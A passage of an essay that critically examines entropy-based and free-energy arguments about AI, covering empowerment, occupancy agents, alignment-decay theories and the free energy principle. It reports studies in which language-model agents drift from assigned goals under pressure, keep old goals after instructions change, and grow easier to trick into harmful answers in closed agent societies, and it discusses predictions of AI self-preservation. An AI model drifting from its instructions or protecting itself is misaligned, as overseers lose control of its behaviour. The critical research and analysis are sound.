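and x₀ has dropped out. Gravity, springs and poles can make the predictable part as complicated as one likes without changing the result. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) contains the same result in another setting: when the strength of the noise does not depend on the state, it fixes the entropy of paths.

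The objection does not apply to the hallway example because the randomness there varies from place to place. There are three ways to go on from the landing and only one from the closet. If random jostling were equally likely to leave the person in any of three spots in the closet, both places would have an entropy of ln 3 and the force would disappear. In the simulations, by contrast, the heat reservoir jostles the moving parts equally strongly wherever they are.

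Kappen considers, among other possibilities, that the walls absorb the particles that hit them. Absorption would remove paths from the count, so the entropy would depend on the distance to a wall, and the walls would be responsible for all of the behavior. But the collisions in the simulations are elastic. An elastic bounce only replaces a path with its mirror image, so Kappen concludes that it doesn't change the entropy.

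Kappen allows another possibility, that hidden variables explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. If one tracks only some parts of a system, its next step can depend on more than the tracked state, and the path entropy no longer splits into a sum over steps. Hidden variables would not explain the particle in the box or the pole, and Wissner-Gross and Freer do not list them among the conditions for their results.

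The remaining escape changes the quantity. As the time between steps shrinks to zero, the ordinary path entropy diverges, and one can instead use a relative entropy, which measures how far the system's paths depart from those of a reference system. With the same noise in both, it equals

K(x₀) = ½ E[∫ u²/ν dt],

where u is the difference between the predictable movements of the two systems and E is an average over paths. This can depend on the starting point, so it can produce a force. It also depends on the reference system, which Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify. Someone who could choose the reference freely could obtain a wide range of behavior, and the word "entropy" would no longer explain why the system does one thing and not another.

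Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. Their simulated systems did move, however, and a later simulation suggests how that can happen. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) starts from the same entropy formula, but its program replaces the exact probability of each sampled path with the square of the path's spread, meaning how far its points lie from their average position. A path that runs into an obstacle spreads less than one in the open, so the calculated force points toward open space. The spread measures room to move, which does vary from place to place. If the 2013 programs relied on a similar estimate, their behavior was real, but the path entropy does not explain it.

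### Real particles do not look ahead

In *The New Yorker* in 2013, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the physics was made up, because real objects do not behave this way. The science writer Philip Ball defended the work at first but later partly agreed with them. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) still thought that physicists could learn from asking what would happen under an invented law, as cosmologists often do. But he found the claims of Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, exaggerated. Its promotional video said that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to, and Ball could not tell whether it had made any money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulated market.

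Ball's defense is reasonable for exploratory physics, but a prediction about a real machine needs evidence that the force, or something equivalent, acts in that machine.

Real entropic forces don't depend on predicting the future. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) lists several examples, including hard spheres that form crystals and elongated particles that line up, although nothing attracts them to each other. In the paper's simulation, agents wander at random over a grid and stop when they touch at least two others. They form chains that cross the grid once they fill about 46 percent of it, compared with about 59 percent for agents placed at random that don't move. Hornischer and colleagues also found chains among agents that sample future paths and use them to steer. Since similar patterns appear with and without foresight, the patterns alone are poor evidence that a system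 is maximizing the entropy of its future.

### Empowerment

Kappen's objection does not apply to engineers who build a machine to keep its options open, because they can choose a quantity that does vary from state to state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in 2005 and called it empowerment. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later:

empowerment(x₀) = max [H(X) − H(X | A)].

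Here H is entropy, X is the state at the horizon, and A is the sequence of actions. The first term is large when many outcomes are possible. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty about X that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences.

Suppose two buttons always light their own lamps. Pressing them equally often gives an empowerment of ln 2, or about 0.69. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.37. If the lamps light at random regardless of which button is pressed, empowerment is zero, even though the outcome is just as uncertain. Maximizing empowerment therefore avoids a known failure of novelty-seeking agents, which can get stuck on random noise such as television static, as *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) notes.

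*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to repairing the causal entropic force. In its "kicked" version, the agent chooses only the first push, and the calculation measures how much that push changes the path afterward and excludes variation the agent doesn't control. The result depends on the starting state because a small push has larger effects in some states than in others, and especially large effects on a balanced pendulum.

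Both quantities were tested on a hanging pendulum with a motor limited to one newton-meter of torque. The controller, which looked half a second ahead, swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top, then held it there with very small torques. Reaching the top took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and 10 with the kicked version. A controller using empowerment also balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

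Even here, Tiomkin and colleagues had to decide how to treat noise. The system amplifies random torques just as it amplifies deliberate ones, which tends to cancel the differences between states. To compare states, they therefore added a fixed uncertainty to the observation of the final angle. This uncertainty sets how finely the controller can distinguish outcomes, and the laws of motion do not determine it.

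### Maximum occupancy and survival

A second design objective rewards variety in what the agent does. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call it the maximum occupancy principle. The agent chooses its policy to maximize

E[Σₜ γᵗ (α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action))].

The weight α sets how much variety in the agent's actions counts, β sets how much variety in their results counts, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. In many of the experiments β is zero, so only variety in actions counts.

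The three objectives agree about the closet and the landing but differ in other places. The table gives their values one step ahead, with β = 0 for occupancy.

| Place | Path entropy | Empowerment | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closet with one action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing with three doors | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Room with one action that leads to one of three places at random | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
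| Closet with three buttons that do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

Over longer periods, the occupancy objective has an exact solution. With α = 1, β = 0 and actions whose results are certain, the value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(γ V(next state)),

and the probability of each action is proportional to exp(γ V(next state)). In the hallway, suppose that the three rooms are dead ends like the closet. All four then have value 0 and the landing has value ln 3. With γ = 0.9, the agent goes right about 73 percent of the time, and as γ approaches 1 this approaches the 3/4 that comes from counting paths equally.

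The answer depends heavily on the list of actions. If a programmer replaces "stay" in the closet with "stand", "sit" and "lie down", the agent can collect ln 3 there at every step forever. The value of the closet rises to ln 3/(1 − 0.9), or about 11, and the agent goes left more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also show that the preference for places with more actions disappears if one measures entropy relative to a default policy. If the default policy gives every action equal probability, the agent in the hallway goes each way half the time, so the choice of reference decides the result, as it does with Kappen's relative entropy.

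The principle can produce quite lifelike behavior in realistic surroundings. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in a grid of four rooms with a little food in each. The agent lost one unit of energy per step and could move only while it had some left. The occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms, but when its energy ran low it went to the food with hardly any variation, even though it received no reward for eating. An agent that maximized food mostly stayed near one source, and one that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

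Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that such results depend largely on a survival constraint. The programmers describe death as a state in which the only action is to stay there forever. That state has no future entropy, so an agent that maximizes entropy avoids it. If an agent that ran out of energy instead reappeared on a random square with a full supply, the formula would be the same, but the agent would have no reason to avoid running out and might even prefer to.

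Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, largely accept the point, though Moreno-Bote is one of the principle's originators. They write that survival enters implicitly through the treatment of terminal states, but they still see an advantage over methods in which a designer states a preference for survival and tunes its strength. On a five-by-five grid with uncertain food in two opposite corners, their occupancy agent traveled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps. An agent based on active inference, a method from the free energy family of arguments, did so 3.8 times, even when its settings were adjusted to give a similar lifespan and similarly varied actions. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight moves away.

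The best reply to Kiefer is that death removes an animal's options, so the programmers are describing the world and not adding a goal. That seems fair for animals, but it is harder to say which state corresponds to death for software. Developers can stop a program and restart it later from the same file, or run many copies at once, and when a conversation ends for one copy, the others can continue. Anyone who predicts that an AI system will protect itself because it maximizes future options has to decide first which state counts as its death, and the entropy formula doesn't specify this.

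### Systems trained on another objective

At most, the simulations show that maximizing a suitable measure of future variety is enough to produce some intelligent-looking behavior. The prediction about AI needs the converse, that anything intelligent maximizes such a measure, and chess is a counterexample. Hornischer and colleagues describe a chess player's strategy as maximizing future moves without losing the king. Checkmate ends the game for the winner too, so a player following this strategy would put off winning for as long as possible, while a program trained to win delivers checkmate.

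Language models also train on objectives that do not include the variety of their own futures. In pretraining, the model does best when its probabilities match those of the text. After "two plus two equals", training pushes nearly all of the probability onto one continuation, which lowers the entropy of the model's output. In reinforcement learning, developers sometimes add a bonus for the policy's entropy, mainly to keep the system trying different actions, but the bonus is one term among others, and they choose its size.

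A trained system might still keep its options open because that helps it achieve something else. This is the idea of instrumental convergence, and theorems about a quantity called POWER make one version of it precise. This argument starts from goals rather than from entropy, and it predicts different behavior. If the system's goal is in the closet, a capable system that pursues it goes left every time, while one that maximizes occupancy goes right about 73 percent of the time. Researchers could look for this difference in trained agents by offering them a valuable outcome that permanently closes off their other options.

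## The second law, expansion and the decay of alignment

The second law gives the direction of change in an isolated system but not its speed. Coal, for example, can lie in a cellar for centuries before anyone burns it. Predicting anything about AI from the law therefore requires a further claim about which changes actually happen. Most of the problems with the arguments for expansion and for the decay of alignment are in the claims they add to the law.

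### What England proved

*The Entropy Principle and the Influence of Sociological Pressures on SETI* (2010) makes an early version of the expansion argument. It suggests that the entropy law could be a primary cause of intelligent species and technological civilization, because these raise a planet's entropy as quickly as possible. The paper adds "as quickly as possible" to the second law, and coal sitting unburned in a cellar is enough to refute that addition as a general law.

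Effective accelerationists cite a better source, the physicist Jeremy England. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* claims, based on his work, that the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013) derives a minimum for the entropy that anything must produce in order to copy itself. The derivation starts from a fact about matter in contact with surroundings at temperature T. A sequence of events that gives off heat Q is exp(Q/T) times as likely as the same sequence run backward (with k again set to 1). Suppose that a replicator makes copies at rate g, and that a copy falls apart into its raw materials, by the reverse of the copying process, at rate δ. Averaging over all the ways in which copying can happen gives

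q/T + s ≥ ln(g/δ),

where q is the average heat given off per copy and s is the change in the entropy of the material that becomes the copy.

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and whose bonds last about four years. The ratio of the copying rate to the decay rate is about 35,000, so each copy must produce entropy of at least 10.5. For DNA, whose bonds last about 30 million years, the minimum at the same copying speed is about 26.

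The inequality sets a minimum for the heat a replicator gives off. A replicator that gives off ten times the minimum also satisfies the inequality, and it need not copy itself any faster. Rearranged, the inequality limits the growth rate to at most δ exp(q/T + s). Giving off more heat raises this limit, but so does a higher decay rate δ.

The claim about favored futures comes from England's later work on what he called dissipative adaptation (2015). It concerns matter that an outside force keeps driving, such as particles in an oscillating field, while the matter loses heat to its surroundings. Start the system in state A and compare the chances of finding it in B or in C after a fixed time. The exact result is

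P(B)/P(C) = (R_B/R_C) × (M_C/M_B).

R_B is the probability of returning from B to A when the drive runs in reverse, and M_B is the average of exp(−Q/T) over journeys from A to B. R_C and M_C are the same quantities for C.

If every journey to B gives off heat of 5T and every journey to C gives off 2T, then M_C/M_B is e³, or about 20. If the return journeys are equally likely, B is about 20 times as likely as C, which is the effect the accelerationists have in mind. But if the return from B is a hundred times less likely than the return from C, C is about five times as likely as B. Variation in the heat can also reverse the result. If half of the journeys to B give off 10T and the other half give off none, the average is still 5T, but M_B is about 0.5, and with equally likely returns C is nearly four times as likely as B.

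Moreover, Q is the heat a system gives off on the way to a state, which may differ from the heat it gives off once there. Sand on a vibrating plate, for example, collects along the lines where the plate stands still. Chvykov, England and colleagues found something similar in 2021 with a group of small robots that flapped their arms. The group spent most of its time in the arrangements where the flapping jostled it least.

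So greater dissipation implies greater likelihood only when other things are equal, and for AI nobody can tell whether they are. The formula does apply to a training run, because a computer is driven matter that gives off heat. But using it to compare two rival sets of goals would require the probability, for each set, of the whole run happening backward, which nobody can estimate.

### From likely to wanted to good

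Even if systems that capture a lot of energy do turn out to be more likely, it would not follow that they want energy, since a hurricane dissipates an enormous amount of it without wanting anything.

An evolutionary argument is stronger, and it doesn't need thermodynamics. The AI systems that people copy most become the most common, and later systems descend mostly from those. But this doesn't predict the systems' goals either. Wheat covers more than 200 million hectares because people plant it, not because it seeks land. Developers likewise copy the models that customers pay for, and they might well stop copying one that visibly sought energy for itself.

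More careful attempts at a physics of intelligence have to take the goal from outside the physics. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, begins with an agent's causal footprint, which is roughly the extra dissipation that follows from its actions compared with staying passive. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest has a huge footprint. Fagan then applies a "projection operator" that keeps only the part of the footprint relevant to a goal, and defines intelligence as this goal-directed work divided by the amount of information the agent processes irreversibly. Opening a dam to irrigate fields and opening it to flood a town might have equal footprints, so whoever uses the theory has to choose an operator that counts one and leaves out the other. The ratio also rises when an agent does the same work with less irreversible processing, which is hard to reconcile with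 the idea that intelligence exists to produce entropy.

Nothing in physics supports the step from "will be wanted" to "is good". A civilization that burns its fuel in a century and one that makes it last ten thousand years both eventually turn it into heat. The second law gives no basis for preferring either, so anyone who prefers one must have another reason. Accelerationists can reply that they value growth, knowledge or the survival of conscious beings, and that physics shows only that growth is possible. That position is coherent, but it gives people who don't already share those values no reason to agree.

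### The Second Law of Intelligence

The argument for decay replaces molecules with goals. Fadli treats each setting of a model's parameters as a state that assigns a probability to every goal on a list. The absence of persistent corrective feedback stands in for isolation. The ethical entropy S then changes according to

dS/dt = σ − γ.

Here σ is the rate at which training produces entropy, through random noise and flaws in the reward, and γ is the rate of corrective "alignment work". The proposed Second Law of Intelligence is that if σ is never negative, S cannot fall without alignment work.

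But σ can be negative, contrary to Fadli's argument that noise always adds entropy on average. An example with two goals shows this. A model with a probability of 0.9 on one goal has an entropy of 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Suppose noise moves that probability to 0.8 or 1.0, with equal probability. The entropy becomes either 0.50 or 0, so the average falls to 0.25. Other kinds of noise would raise the average, depending on how the parameters determine the goals. If the model already gives both goals equal probability, its entropy is at the maximum, and noise can only reduce it.

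Ordinary training can reduce entropy too. If developers place the coin at random in the video game described earlier, the agent learns to go to the coin and not just to the right, which concentrates probability on one goal. Fadli could count this as alignment work, but then the law means only that entropy rises unless something lowers it. The system also isn't isolated in the physicist's sense, because every training step brings in data from outside.

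Low ethical entropy also does not guarantee alignment, because a model that puts all of its probability on a single harmful goal has an ethical entropy of zero, the same as a perfectly aligned model.

Fadli derives a threshold for the alignment work that a model needs, (λ/2) ln N, where N is the number of parameters and λ measures how sensitive the model is to changes in them. For seven billion parameters and λ = 1.2, the threshold is 13.6. In simulations, entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 nats with no alignment work, and fell to zero with one and a half times the threshold amount. Fadli solved the equation above numerically and trained no model for these simulations, so they show what the equation implies but don't test whether any network obeys it.

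### Measuring ethical entropy

The follow-up paper does examine real models. Its states are five kinds of answer: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, a proper refusal, a needless refusal, and an irrelevant reply. Fadli collected 100 answers to each of 100 prompts from every model and used a trained classifier to sort them. The entropy across these states averaged 0.70 nats for less-aligned models and 0.12 for models tuned to follow instructions.

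This probably shows that tuning makes models more consistent, but entropy is a poor measure of whether they behave well. A model that helped with every harmful request would score zero, while one that answered a borderline question half the time and declined it the other half, with good reason in both cases, would score 0.69. Using three categories instead of five also lowered the estimates by 0.15 to 0.22 nats, which is more than the whole entropy of the tuned models. For two of the four model families, Fadli had no access to an untuned model and used an older released one instead.

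The paper's best-known number, 0.012 nats per step, is the inferred alignment work, the difference between a drift of 0.012 to 0.013 in the less-aligned models and almost none in the tuned ones. It is easily mistaken for the speed at which aligned models go bad. Fadli assumed that the less-aligned models produced entropy at a constant rate over 1,000 simulated interactions. At 0.013 nats per step, that would add 13 nats, but five categories allow at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which a model starting from zero would reach after about 124 steps. The paper's conversational example, in which entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions, implies a rate of about 0.0007, less than a tenth of the reported rate.

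The theory could not explain such drift anyway, because it attributes rising entropy to noise in training, and talking to a finished model does not ordinarily change its parameters. The cause would have to be something in the conversation. One candidate is context dilution, the idea that a model's original instructions lose influence as more text accumulates after them. This would also lead to drift over a long conversation, and repeating the instructions should reduce it.

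### Closed societies of agents

In Wang and colleagues' more exact definition, a society of agents is isolated if its next state depends only on its current state and not on the human standard of safety. The state consists of all the agents' parameters. In each round, the agents generate text and then train on it. Under these conditions, the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that the parameters never gain information about the standard, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot restore detail that the first copy lost.

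The theorem is sound, but it allows the information to stay the same. A society that kept an exact copy of its first model would lose none of it. Having information about a standard also doesn't guarantee obeying it, since someone can know the law very well and still break it.

To get an actual decline, Wang and colleagues add an argument about rare behavior. If a kind of safe answer has probability p, a sample of N texts misses it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 37 percent for p = 1/1,000 and N = 1,000. They assume that when a sample lacks such answers and similar ones, training tends to make them rarer still. This mechanism is plausible, and it can be tested because a sample of 10,000 would miss the same answers only about 0.005 percent of the time.

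It has little to do with the second law, however. The entropy of the agents' output falls as it concentrates on fewer kinds of text, whereas Wang and colleagues describe safety as a low-entropy state that decays as entropy rises. One of their proposed remedies would reduce entropy by filtering out "high-entropy" text, while another would preserve it by making the agents' output more random.

Part of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents adopted a joke religion called Crustafarianism and joined in a thread about destroying human civilization. Posting on a forum does not by itself retrain an agent, so the theorem doesn't cover these cases. The researchers explain the thread by saying that the expanding context diluted the agents' safety constraints, which is the rival explanation and works just as well without thermodynamics.

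Their laboratory experiment comes closer to the theory. It used agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one version, an agent that wrote questions and an agent that answered them trained each other. In the other, agents talked among themselves and saved summaries in a memory. Over 20 rounds, the agents in both versions became less truthful and easier to trick into giving harmful answers. In the first version, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

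Safety did erode, but isolation may not have been the cause. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even without a closed society. Testing whether isolation mattered would require comparing these agents with others trained for just as long on human-written text. If safety eroded equally fast in both groups, the result would no longer support the argument from isolation.

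### Goal drift in language model agents

The proposed laws of decay disagree about its shape. Fadli's constant rate gives a straight line, while Liu (2026), in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, proposes that disorder in teams of agents grows exponentially. Liu calls this an engineering principle, not a physical law. Liu's most concrete result concerns messages between agents that silently fail to arrive. In about 100,000 trials, failure rates reached 69 to 98 percent. A protocol for verifying delivery, which an engineer could have devised without referring to entropy, brought them down to about zero.

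Other researchers have measured drift without assuming any such law. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that several models gave to each next token with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They measured the difference as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Over conversations of about ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a level and did not keep growing. They call this level an equilibrium, meaning only that the divergence had stopped changing on average. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent.

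Dongre and colleagues infer a restoring force because divergence tended to drop after a turn in which it was high. But unrelated random numbers show the same pattern. After a six, for example, the next roll of a die is usually lower. For unrelated numbers, a line fitted to each change against the current value has a slope of −1. Without reminders, the slopes for three models were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The simplest reading is that divergence in one turn had little effect on divergence in the next, so there was no accumulating drift for a restoring force to counteract. This is evidence against steady decay, though only over short conversations.

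Longer tests did find drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set a goal, such as low carbon emissions, and later messages pressed the agent toward a competing one, such as profit. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less the agent invested in line with its goal than it did without the pressure. When the instructions stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced the scores considerably.

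In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a time as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch. Most models drifted more after a longer first phase, as context dilution predicts. To test that explanation, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. If distance from the instructions were the cause, drift should have stayed about the same, but in nearly every case it was much lower. They then restored the incoming messages and replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these meaningless replies. The agents seem to have been largely imitating their own earlier behavior, although Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

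Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the investment test on newer models, which developers have since replaced. Under pressure these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

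Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Imitation of past behavior easily explains this, but an entropic tendency to spread over possible goals does not, because it should have weakened the agents' pursuit of the old goal as it would any other.

Drift also has a direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with instructions that favored one value over another and code comments arguing for the opposite. When the instructions told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed, it increasingly performed the check anyway, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. When the instructions required the check and the comments favored speed, it hardly ever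 skipped the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry on other pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted from privacy toward usefulness, the opposite direction from the other two. Saebo and colleagues suggest that its training instilled weaker safety values.

GPT-5 mini's behavior also shows a weakness of entropy as a measure of drift. The model went from always skipping the check to always performing it, and entropy is zero in both cases. Someone who measured entropy only at the start and the end would detect no drift, although the model had completely abandoned its instructions.

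### Landauer's limit

Thermodynamics does bind AI systems in one definite way. To erase a bit is to set a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. This lowers the entropy of the cell by k ln 2, so its surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature T means heat of at least kT ln 2. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it comes to

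1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Nvidia rates its B200, a chip that data centers use to train and run AI models, at about 1,000 watts and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 150 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. An operation may erase more than one bit, but even if it erased 32, the chip would use about five million times the minimum.

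*Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) seeks to use Landauer's principle to rule out extravagant claims about superintelligence, as the second law rules out perpetual motion. The principle does exclude unlimited irreversible computation on a limited supply of energy, but it still allows a great deal of computation. A one-gigawatt data center operating at the limit could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second.

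Landauer's limit depends on the temperature and the number of bits, not on what the bits mean. Suppose developers train one copy of a model to help its users and another to deceive them. Both copies perform the same operations for each token and use about the same energy, so neither the limit nor the cost of electricity gives either copy an advantage. An AI system may still seek energy as a means to some other goal, but that is instrumental convergence, which also applies to money.

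## The free energy principle and what agents prefer

The free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston began to develop in the 2000s, seems to explain what a system prefers, which the second law does not. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) states the principle informally as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". If that were true in the ordinary sense of the words, one could predict that any lasting AI system would work to preserve itself.

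People often use "the free energy principle" to refer to three ideas at once. Variational free energy is a quantity that statisticians minimize to make difficult inferences. Active inference is a method of building agents that use a related quantity to choose their actions. Friston's principle is the general claim that anything in nature that persists behind a certain kind of statistical boundary can be described as minimizing variational free energy. The statistical method and the agents work whether or not this claim is true.

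### Variational free energy

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of someone knocking on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Suppose that half of the melons in the shop are ripe, and that a ripe melon sounds resonant with probability 0.9 and an unripe one with probability 0.3. The probability that a melon is ripe and resonant is 0.45, and the probability that it is unripe and resonant is 0.15, so the total probability of a resonant sound is 0.6. If the melon sounds resonant, then by Bayes' theorem it is ripe with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75.

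The total was easy to find because there were only two hidden states to add up. With a hundred unknown yes-or-no facts, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms. Variational inference avoids it. One chooses a trial distribution q(s) over the hidden states s and adjusts it to minimize

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o),

where o is the observation and p(s|o) is the correct answer from Bayes' theorem. KL divergence is never negative, so F can never be less than −ln p(o), the surprise of the observation. For the melon, the surprise is −ln 0.6, or about 0.511.

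| Probability of "ripe" under q | KL divergence | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.144 | 0.511 | 0.655 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.511 | 0.583 |

The formula seems to require the correct answer in advance, but one can rearrange it as

F = Σ q(s) E(s) − H(q), with E(s) = −ln p(o, s),

where H is entropy. This version needs only the joint probabilities, 0.45 and 0.15. With q at 0.50, the average of E is 1.348 and the entropy is 0.693, which gives 0.655 again.

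The rearranged formula has the same form as thermodynamic free energy at a temperature of 1, and the q that minimizes it is the Boltzmann distribution for the "energy" E. But E is the negative logarithm of a probability, not a physical energy measured in joules. If the shopper had believed that 90 percent of the melons were ripe, the lowest possible F would have been 0.174, with no change in the melon's heat.

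### Preferences in active inference

A better q reduces the divergence but doesn't change the surprise. Reducing the surprise requires acting to get a different observation. A shopper who acted only to reduce surprise would look for melons that sound resonant, because that sound is more probable. But if nine melons in ten were unripe, a dull sound would have a probability of 0.64, and the same shopper would look for dull-sounding melons. The probability of an observation is a poor measure of its value, so designers of active inference agents add a separate distribution for what the agent prefers.

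Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe how such an agent works. It has a model of how its actions change the state of its surroundings, which it improves with experience. It uses the model to compare plans, meaning fixed sequences of actions, which researchers in this field call policies. If the agent can observe its state directly, the score of a plan at each future step is

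G = KL[Q(s | plan) || P*(s)] − expected information gain.

Q is the agent's forecast of where the plan will take it, and P* is the preference distribution. The divergence between them is called the risk. The information gain makes plans more probable if they would teach the agent about its surroundings. G is the expected free energy, and plans with a lower total G over the steps ahead are more probable.

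The agent's goal is in P*, and somebody has to supply it. Torresan and colleagues point out that minimizing free energy does not produce goals by itself, and that choosing P* amounts to designing a reward function. A short calculation shows why. Give each state a reward r(s) and let P*(s) be proportional to exp(r(s)). If a plan is certain to lead to state s, its risk is

−ln P*(s) = −r(s) + constant,

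so the plan with the least risk is the one with the most reward. Since this works for any reward function over a finite list of states, an active inference agent can have any goal that one can write as such a function. In larger applications, researchers often take the reward from an existing reinforcement learning task and mark high reward as the preferred observation. Some designs learn P* from experts, but the goal then comes from the experts.

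Torresan and colleagues tested four versions of P*, with ten agents each, on a three-by-three grid. The agents had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right in four moves, and 6 of the 256 possible plans did so. "Hard" preferences put nearly all of the probability on one square, while "soft" ones spread it according to distance. Some agents had a different preference for each step, which marked out a path. All ten agents with hard preferences and a marked path reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onward. Without a marked path, the success rate fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 percent in most episodes.

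The drop came partly from the risk term, which can favor plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose P* gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A plan the agent knows will succeed spends three steps on non-goal squares, each with a risk of 4.6, and reaches the goal on the fourth. Its total risk is 13.9. If the agent has no idea where a plan leads, it gives all nine squares equal probability, and the risk is 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over four steps. The unfamiliar plan scores better, although it may well fail. The agents usually reached the corner anyway, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step.

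Supporters of active inference can fairly say that a designer knows what such an agent prefers, because the designer wrote its preferences down. That would be an advantage over a network whose goals nobody can read from its parameters. But the advantage comes only from writing the preferences down, and the grid experiment shows that even written preferences are not enough to determine what the agent does.

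### The dark room

The dark room problem is the question of why living things, if they minimize surprise, don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Nothing unexpected would happen to them in such a room. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about the problem for more than a decade.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the model. If an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.01 to being in the dark without food, its surprise is 4.6 there and only 0.01 in its usual surroundings, so it leaves. A second reply is that expected free energy favors plans that yield information, and an agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn.

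The first reply works by putting the animal's needs into its model. An animal whose model gave darkness a probability of 0.99 would stay in the room and starve. The animal also has to keep treating darkness as improbable whatever it experiences, whereas an ordinary forecaster who spent a year in the dark would come to expect more of it. So the number 0.01 is a preference written as a probability, and predicting what the animal will do requires knowing why it has that preference. Natural selection is a good explanation for animals, since it would have favored those that left the room whether or not they minimized free energy.

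Curiosity does not remove the need for preferences either. It may lead an agent to leave one room, but once the agent has learned all it can about the whole building, only P* gives it a reason to prefer the kitchen to the cellar.

### Markov blankets

Nobody wrote a preference distribution for systems like bacteria, but Friston's free energy principle is supposed to derive one from the fact that they persist. The derivation begins with a boundary called a Markov blanket.

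The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks of probabilities. The Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to predicting it. Bruineberg and colleagues adapt Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Once someone knows that there was movement, learning that the cat caused it does not change the probability that the alarm rang. The Markov blanket of movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm rang, knowing that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

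Friston uses a Markov blanket to separate a thing from its surroundings. The thing's internal states must be independent of the external states once the blanket's states are known. The blanket has sensory states, which the internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which the external states do not directly influence. In Friston and colleagues' picture of a bacterium, the cell's surface is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.

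The derivation then assumes that the whole system has settled into a steady state, with a long-run probability p(x) for each state x. Write I(x) = −ln p(x) for the surprise of a state. Apart from random jostling, the system moves at the rate

f(x) = −Γ∇I(x) + Q∇I(x),

where ∇I is the slope of the surprise and Γ is the strength of the jostling. The first term carries the system toward less surprising states. The second carries it around among equally surprising ones, much as the red, green and blue lamps kept cycling in one direction.

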